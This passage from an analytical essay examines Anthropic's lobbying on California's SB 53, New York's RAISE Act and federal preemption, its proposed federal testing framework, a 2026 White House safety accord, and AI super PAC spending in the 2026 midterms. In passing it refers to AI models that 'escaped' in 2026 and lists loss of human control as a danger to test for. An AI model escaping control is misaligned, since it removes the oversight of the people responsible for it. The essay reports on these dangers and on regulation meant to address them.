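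Newsom would probably have signed a transparency law even without Anthropic, because he had appointed the group whose recommendations it followed. The bill also had votes to spare in the Senate, where the final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Anthropic's endorsement probably mattered most in answering companies that called the rules unworkable. Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter, and it could point out that it already did most of what the law required.

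A law that requires what careful companies already do can still be useful. Anthropic argued that competition would otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon its plan quietly, because the company has to publish any major change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The company can still weaken the plan if it is willing to defend the change in public.

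### New York, Illinois and the claim of credit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The original version prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it too, partly because he thought the state could impose huge fines for minor technical breaches.

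In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The new version requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It dropped the ban on dangerous releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York went further than California by creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. The super PAC Leading the Future has since spent money opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors.

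Amodei counts RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. But the legislature passed RAISE while one of Anthropic's co-founders was criticising it, so the company can only have helped later, when Hochul was deciding what to sign. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the version she chose. If Anthropic had said nothing, the rest of the industry would still have pressed her to narrow the bill, and SB 53 would still have been a convenient model.

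Anthropic's influence in California may have reached New York this way. If the company deserves some credit for SB 53, it is also partly responsible for what New York lost by copying it. But Hochul might have vetoed New York's original bill, leaving the state with nothing.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Anthropic says it requires transparency about risks and testing similar to that required by the California and New York laws. Amodei says the company helped pass SB 315 but doesn't explain how, so his claim is harder to check than the one about SB 53. Illinois legislators also had the other two states' laws to work from, so they needed less technical help from any company.

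People who disagree about these laws often compare them with different alternatives. Amodei compares them with having no law, as was the case in every state before 2025. Critics compare SB 53 with SB 1047, or the final RAISE Act with the version the legislature first passed. Amodei's comparison seems fairer for California, because Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill. It's less obviously fair for New York, where the governor hadn't vetoed the earlier version.

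### The fight over preemption

Anthropic's work on state AI laws would achieve little if Congress overrode those laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured federal preemption. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban and asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead.

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The ban had a better chance of surviving than that margin suggests, because senators voted only after a compromise had collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a five-year version and then withdrew her support, saying it didn't do enough to protect children and creative artists. Dozens of state attorneys general and many Republican governors also objected.

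Senator Blackburn's reasons for opposing the proposed ban on state AI laws had little to do with frontier AI, and the ban would probably have failed without Anthropic's opposition. Anthropic gave senators a reply to the claim that state laws would cripple the industry. That might have mattered if the vote had been closer, but it's hard to find a senator whose vote it changed.

The White House then tried to weaken state laws without Congress. When Newsom signed SB 53, the law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the law would revive attempts to put federal policy ahead of state law. Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. The president can't repeal a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge these laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states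 whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, states couldn't create or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", a ban that would probably cover most of SB 53 and RAISE. Independent auditors would audit OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

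House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Still, the draft would have restored the audits that California had removed from SB 53, and its ban on state rules would have ended after three years, unlike the lasting ban in the 1965 tobacco law. But AI can change a great deal in three years, and states would have had no way to respond if the audits turned out to be useless.

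Congress hasn't enacted a general ban on state AI laws, which suits Anthropic better than the companies that wanted one. But Anthropic also prefers federal rules. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the federal government was better placed to handle frontier safety than a patchwork of states. Anthropic might therefore accept a federal law preempting state laws if it were strong enough.

### A power to block dangerous models

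In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which describes the federal law it wants. Amodei compares the approach to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. An outside body would have to test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- automated AI research that makes the other three worse

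Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release if tests show an unacceptable risk. It also wants civil penalties for companies that break the rules. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

A government agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing. Private testers might hire scarce experts more quickly. But if developers could choose and pay their own testers, strict testers would lose business to lenient ones. The government would have to inspect the testers closely, which again requires officials who understand frontier models.

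A power to block releases could also be abused for political ends. Anthropic had its own reason to worry, because in the same month the Commerce Department's export controls took its models offline. The company therefore wants to limit the power to the four dangers and to include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The framework goes well beyond what Anthropic would accept in 2024, when it asked California not to prescribe safety standards. Amodei wrote at the time that stricter rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once developers had learned which practices worked. The framework came a little under two years later, which fits what he said. But the delay meant that when the models escaped in 2026, no state or federal law prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases, as SB 1047 would have done.

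By September, senators were negotiating over similar ideas. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Neither the Senate draft nor Anthropic's framework has become law.

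The Senate draft resembles Anthropic's framework, but that doesn't mean Anthropic caused it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed in September 2025 to bar advanced AI systems from the market unless their developers took part in federal testing. The incidents of summer 2026 then gave Congress a much more vivid reason to act. OpenAI had also begun calling for mandatory national safety rules, according to Forkast.

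Senators would therefore probably have discussed a blocking power even without Anthropic. The company may have made the idea easier to support, because senators can answer warnings that the rule would destroy the industry by pointing out that a leading developer asked for it. Anthropic may also influence how Congress limits the power. If the final law covers only the four dangers Anthropic named, the company will have had a real effect, and critics could reasonably ask which other dangers the law left out.

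The Senate draft is a gamble for Anthropic because it would override state laws. If Congress passed it with strong testing rules, it would protect the country far better than SB 53 does. But legislators could drop the blocking power to win the last few votes and still keep the override, which would cancel the state laws Anthropic claims credit for.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

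The companies agreed to monitor frontier models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. Besides the outside auditor and the board committee, an internal team would check that these controls worked. The companies also promised to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he didn't say who would be on it.

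Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the solution and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text is consistent with both views, because it mentions future laws but sets no date for them and commits nobody to supporting them. Mark Zuckerberg stressed the companies' promise of "robust internal controls", which is closer to Sacks's reading.

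| | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Companies describe how they use them | Mandatory testing | Promised audits |
| Government can block a release | No | Yes, for four dangers | No |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties | None |

Anthropic got a promise of outside audits but neither of the enforcement powers it had asked for. The accord could also make those powers harder to win, because opponents of a testing law can now say that companies have already agreed to audits and that Congress should wait to see how they work. British ministers used the Responsibility Deal in a similar way.

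The other companies would probably have signed without Anthropic. The White House needed a response to the summer's incidents before the November elections. In a September poll reported by Reuters, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. But Trump presented the accord as proof that a divided industry could govern itself, according to Basu. He would have found that harder to claim if Anthropic, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, had refused to sign.

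Anthropic had something to bargain with, though perhaps not much. Refusing to sign would have given a hostile administration another grievance four days after the company lost its case in the appeals court. The public doesn't know whether Anthropic asked for anything in return for its signature. The reference to future laws could have been its condition for signing, or it could have been in the draft from the beginning.

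State law could make the accord partly enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. If a company wrote the accord's audits into its plan and then skipped them, California could fine it. Anthropic could add the audits to its plan without waiting for Congress, and the other signatories would then have to explain why they hadn't done the same.

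## What did campaign money achieve in the 2026 midterms?

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily in 2026 to influence who would sit in Congress. Two super PAC networks did most of the spending in federal races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action.

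### The two networks

Leading the Future came first, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million network that would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network spends through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Citation Needed also lists an affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI.

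The model for this spending was Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, rewarding allies in both parties, and punishing candidates who want rules the industry dislikes. If the threat works, much of the money can go unspent.

A Leading the Future spokesperson said in February 2026 that the network had raised $125 million, but in June WYSU (2026) put the total at just over $75 million. Some of the difference was probably pledges that donors had not yet paid. For example, the network had announced $50 million from the Brockmans but never received the second half.

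Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It works with three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, the group passed $80 million in June. Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July, so it has supplied at most about 40% of the money. Carson told the Associated Press that the group had raised $30 million from other donors before Anthropic gave anything.

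### What Anthropic's money may pay for

Early press reports said that Anthropic was paying for election campaigns. Rozen's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said the company would spend the money to back candidates, and Bloomberg Government's headline said much the same. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) wrongly described the recipient as a super PAC, when the money went to the nonprofit.

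In July Anthropic said that neither gift could pay for election campaigns at any level of government. Its February announcement had mentioned public education but not this limit, so the reporters' mistake was understandable, especially as Public First Action was already backing candidates such as Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee.

The limit may have made little difference to the campaigns, because Public First Action's network could easily pay for them without using Anthropic's gifts. Public First Action had raised at least $60 million from other donors by July. Super PACs that favour safeguards, including some outside its network, had spent nearly $28 million in total on federal races by late June, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

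Amodei's own money carries no such limit. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that he gave $1 million to the Public First network in May. A company and its chief executive are legally separate donors, but opponents of the network's candidates had little reason to emphasize the distinction.

### The New York primary

The two networks fought each other directly only once, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The seat covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is so safely Democratic that the winner of the primary is effectively elected. One of the candidates to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its top target, and Bores said the industry's donors had pledged $10 million to stop him.

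Bores remained competitive after early attacks. Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on advertisements against him by the time a March poll put him at 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. But the poll came from Public First Action, which wanted donors and voters to think he could win.

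Money for Bores then came from several sources. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. Larsen said he was responding to threats against candidates who wanted regulation, and he blamed OpenAI for those threats. The money gave Bores's rivals a new line of attack. Leading the Future called him bought and paid for, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

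Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, and Schlossberg came third with 11%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Published figures for spending to support Bores range from about $10 million to $19 million because they cover different groups and dates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed a much lower figure in early June, before most of the money was spent.

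| Spending for Bores | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.5 million | Super PACs favouring safeguards, up to early June | Transformer |
| Over $10 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic, up to a week before the vote, without Larsen's pledge | Brown and colleagues |
| $13 million | Public First's Democratic super PAC alone | Jenkins |
| About $18 million | Anthropic-linked super PACs and one that Larsen funded | City & State |
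| Nearly $19 million | Three super PACs that supported him | Jenkins |

Stan's figure of about $15 million for Public First's spending on the Bores race is probably too high. Sledge found that the Public First and Leading the Future networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of that, which leaves about $13 million for Public First.

Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. With that money included, outside groups spent about as much to defeat Bores as to elect him. Nadler and Governor Hochul also endorsed Lasher, so he might well have won even if no AI group had taken part.

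Some people think Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The timing somewhat supports this view, because the group supporting him had spent only about $600,000 by the March poll. But Bores was also campaigning and becoming better known, and the later attacks could have caused his loss.

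Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored Bores's AI law. Public First's candidate lost, although Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". If he was right, his network spent $13 million backing one of two candidates who largely agreed about AI. The spending is easier to justify if Hall and Deardorff are right that what legislators work on matters more than how they vote, because Bores, who wrote the law, would probably have given AI more of his time than Lasher will.

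### Safe seats and close races

Both networks did well in the other primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won theirs, and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC. Public First had entered 11 races and lost only Bores's.

Groups can easily get high win rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, whose supporters advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Her tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counts a general election race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party.

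AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Tech Influence Watch. Sataua (2026) notes in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that they spent most of it before November. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and more than two-fifths of that went to the fight over Bores. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him the networks had pulled back because they realised how unpopular AI had become.

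Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest expense in a close race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". We can't tell from this loss whether the advertisements failed to help Graham or helped her too little.

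In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans it backed had lost too, and a bipartisan safety law will need Republican support. In July, Public First Action had announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered supportive.

The Republicans' bad year probably explains most of these losses. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger about data centres helped them in some important races. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Many of those voters were presumably thinking about electricity bills, water or noise, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they want independent testing of frontier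 models.

Another widely quoted result combines AI and crypto money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that super PACs from the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. But most of the losing money went to one race in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so the totals reflect crypto's results more than AI's.

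The $79 million also excludes spending on state elections, although most binding American rules on frontier AI are state laws. By August, more than $20 million of AI money had gone into state races, mostly from Meta and Google, and Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million. A company or donor that wanted to protect SB 53 might achieve more by spending on a few California legislative races than on another congressional primary.

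### Who provoked whom

Some critics think Anthropic created its own opposition. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. Without that involvement, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." If he is right, Anthropic's lobbying led its opponents to spend far more than the company had, and the case for taking part is much weaker.

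| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic gives the amended SB 1047 cautious support |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, which Anthropic criticises |
| July 2025 | The Senate removes the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53 |
| November 2025 | Carson and Stewart announce Public First Action |
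| February 2026 | Anthropic makes its first $20 million gift |

Anthropic's campaign money can't have provoked Leading the Future, because the network launched six months before Anthropic's first donation. Anthropic's lobbying might have played some part, since the company had opposed the ban on state laws and was expanding in Washington. But before August 2025 it had not endorsed any state safety bill as clearly as it later endorsed SB 53, and it had asked for changes that weakened SB 1047. Investors had a more obvious reason to organise that summer, because the Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to let states keep regulating AI. Semafor also links the industry's spending to that defeat. Investors had Fairshake's example to follow too, so they would probably have set up something similar even if Anthropic had stayed quiet.

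There is much stronger evidence that the industry's spending mobilised its opponents than the reverse. Carson's group exists because of Leading the Future, and Larsen gave a similar reason for his money. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in ten days around the time of the New York vote, and credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs. A person quoted by Axios said none of that money came from Anthropic. In June, two Democratic operatives founded another super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, to oppose Leading the Future.

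Leading the Future, by contrast, doesn't seem to have raised its spending in New York in response to the other side's spending. It spent $8.1 million, less than the $10 million that Bores said its donors had pledged at the start, while spending by his supporters rose from about $600,000 in March to nearly $19 million by the vote. The industry's donors might have responded by giving more in other races, but one of the largest gave less than planned.

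That donor was Brockman, whose gift OpenAI's employees had criticised as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In June, OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction, and that he had no plans to give more. In July, some employees said they would give at least $200,000 in total to the Guardrails Alliance. Campaign money can turn a company's own staff against it, even when the company isn't the donor. Anthropic is at less risk of this as long as its employees agree with its politics.

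In early October, Sam Altman told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working, according to a Russian translation of the interview in ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, presented the comment as a confession of failure. Altman was speaking a month before the general election, and he had reason to distance OpenAI from the super PAC that Brockman, the company's president, had helped fund. Still, he is unlikely to have said this if he thought the money was winning support.

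### What other politicians may learn from a lost race

A super PAC can influence the politicians watching a race even if it loses. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was partly warning politicians that they would become targets if they led a push for regulation without the industry's agreement, while Public First was partly promising to defend those who did. As Carson put it, "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

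The New York race could support either message. A state legislator considering a safety bill might notice that Bores, with nearly $19 million behind him, went from obscurity to within four points of a seat in Congress, but also that he lost. The most worrying lesson for supporters of regulation may come from Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and faced no comparable attack from the industry. An ambitious politician could conclude that voting for an AI law is safe but writing one is risky. If enough politicians did, such laws would have too few sponsors despite having plenty of supporters.

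Some politicians weren't deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, refused to back away from AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate in June. But politicians who were deterred are much harder to find, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record.

A warning is also less effective if the group behind it keeps losing races. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for removing Sherrod Brown from the Senate, and many legislators presumably concluded that they could lose their seats if they opposed the crypto industry. In 2026 Brown won despite the industry's $64 million, and White argues that crypto's leverage in Congress has shrunk as a result. Leading the Future never had a victory as famous as Fairshake's, but it has just over $20 million left, enough to pay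 for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

### Why results can't show influence on votes

It is too early to know how the money will affect federal law, because the Congress elected in November doesn't meet until January 2027. Even then, its votes will be hard to interpret, because both networks look for candidates who already share their views. A member who takes their help and later votes their way might have voted that way without it.

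The candidates also made few promises about AI that anyone could hold them to. Jenkins reports that most of the super PACs' advertisements didn't discuss AI. In one survey, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. A candidate who won by campaigning on the cost of living, with an AI group's help, has no mandate from voters to support or oppose testing rules.

Both networks supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Leading the Future, which wants federal preemption, pledged $5 million for him, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to it. Either one network misjudged him, or at least one cared more about good relations with the likely winner than about his position on preemption.

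The effect of crypto's campaign money on policy is also hard to isolate. In 2025, after Fairshake's successful campaign, Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry had wanted. Fairshake's threats may have helped, but President Trump wanted the law too. In June, Kovacevich expected that a Democratic Congress would probably work on bipartisan AI rules whatever the super PACs did. Public First will be tempted to claim credit if those rules pass.

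For better evidence, researchers could look for legislators whose behaviour changed, such as supporters of preemption who dropped it after seeing the 2026 results, or sponsors of safety bills who stopped introducing them after the attacks on Bores. They would need to compare these legislators with similar ones who had less to fear or gain from the networks. This would still miss private decisions, such as a committee chair's choice not to schedule a hearing.

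## Do companies keep their safety positions once they lobby?

Taking part in politics can change a company's own positions. The vacuum argument depends on a careful company continuing to ask for better rules than its rivals want. If its positions soften as it grows, it may want much the same law as its rivals by the time Congress acts.

### OpenAI's changing positions

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful AI models and be able to revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

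A month later Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were drafting the AI Act. Some lawmakers wanted to classify every general-purpose model as high-risk, which would have imposed strict duties on developers. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The European Parliament largely adopted this view in its version of the Act. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have changed the outcome.

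The paper didn't strictly contradict Altman's testimony, because he wanted licences only for models above some capability threshold. But OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future products while resisting them for the one it was selling.

By May 2025 Altman had dropped the idea of licences. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. In 2026 OpenAI partly reversed its position, asking California to strengthen SB 53 and calling for mandatory national safety rules.

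OpenAI's positions have roughly followed the political mood. Congress was worried about ChatGPT in 2023, the White House wanted to beat China in 2025, and the public was alarmed by the incidents of summer 2026. Altman may also have changed his mind for good reasons, since the models of 2023 caused no catastrophe and Chinese developers turned out to be close behind. Either way, a senator who worked on a licensing bill from 2023 to 2025 would have lost the bill's most prominent corporate supporter.

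### Anthropic's move toward stricter rules

Anthropic warned against early rules in 2024, but in June 2026 it asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block releases.

Anthropic may have changed its position because the evidence of danger grew. Its own models became good enough at hacking that the company held one back from wide release. This evidence emerged roughly when Amodei had said in 2024 that it might.

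The other explanation is that regulation became cheaper for Anthropic. At the start of 2025, its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. A law that cost Anthropic $10 million a year would have taken 1% of its revenue at the earlier rate and would take about 0.015% now. Anthropic already gives its models to government testers before release, so a law requiring this would change little for the company.

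The timing of Anthropic's proposals made some people suspicious. Days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, the company suggested that slower AI development might benefit the world if developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Newcomer and Dotan (2026), who write about start-ups, argued the same week that the message was good marketing because it was sincere.

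The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that Anthropic would ask for tests. They differ more on whether it would ask for the government to have the power to block a release. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors could have asked for audits and paperwork, without giving a hostile administration the authority to stop its best product. This is decent evidence for the first explanation, although Anthropic might expect its models to pass the tests more easily than its rivals' models.

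### The pressure to maximise profit

Some people in AI policy think a company's sincerity will make little difference. They argue that a developer has to build frontier models to have any influence over frontier AI. This takes more computing power than it can buy with its own revenue, so it depends on investors and a few large suppliers. These backers could fund someone else, and a developer that might shelve a finished model for ethical reasons is a less attractive investment. They conclude that every company that stays at the frontier ends up acting like a profit maximiser. This can happen even if everyone on its policy team is honest, because managers can stop paying for proposals that would hurt sales.

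The best example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, as it had the legal power to do. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Their threat probably mattered as much as Microsoft's offer, but many of them also had a financial stake in the company.

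Anthropic has similar ties to its suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that it has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he includes other kinds of contract. That is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing quickly to pay its bills.

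Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of stock and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more under certain conditions. Google also sells its own frontier models, so a strict AI law would bind both Google and Anthropic.

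One reply to the argument is that Anthropic buys from competing suppliers, who would lose an enormous customer if they cut it off. Another is that it has money of its own. It held $131 billion before the share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, and Zinner reports that the sale raised about $117 billion more. A company with that much cash can survive a disagreement with one backer, but it could not last long if it fell out with all of them.

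Investors also have less reason to object to a law than to restraint by one company. Customers can go to OpenAI if only Anthropic delays a model, but if a law delays every company's models, Anthropic keeps its market position. Investors who own shares across the whole economy are also better protected from a disaster. So a profit-seeking company can support rules for the industry that it would not adopt alone.

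Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is another problem for the argument, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have signed. A defender could answer that the refusal impressed customers and staff, but if every loss of revenue counts as marketing, no evidence could count against the theory. It's more useful to think of investors and suppliers as a constant pressure. We should expect Anthropic to give way where safety costs it the most money, such as on a rule that would hold back its best model while a rival's stayed on sale.

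### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. Shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes it better evidence than a blog post about what the company expects to do. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains who controls the company:

| Holder | Voting power |
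|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through a shared company | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by trustees with no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Other employees | Votes on a few limited matters |
| Public investors | One vote per share |
| Mainly strategic business partners | Generally none |

Public investors can't remove Amodei for supporting a law that costs them money, and Google and Broadcom can't outvote him. The company's need for computing power and the founders' own interest in a high share price could still influence its positions. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

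Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of this. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty, so members of the public couldn't sue if Anthropic abandoned its safety positions.

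Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it expects to keep asking for regulation. In a passage that Lansing quotes, it warns that the rules it wants could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". It also says that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less transparent competitors. That scrutiny gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want transparency rules for everyone and, if it can't get them, to disclose less.

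The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It includes the possibility that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the section contains little about the risks to people other than investors. That is partly because a prospectus is meant to warn investors, but Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

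He also concludes that Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Such automated research is also one of the dangers Anthropic wants the government to test for, so the company is asking for a law that could interfere with its own plan.

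A company that supports a mandatory slowdown while developing AI as fast as it can isn't necessarily hypocritical. Suppose that slowing down would cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue if every company did it, but 40% if Anthropic did it alone. It could then sincerely support a law that slowed everyone down while refusing to slow down by itself. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would say the same thing, and it would lose nothing by saying so as long as Congress seemed unlikely to act.

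### When the government can take a product off the market

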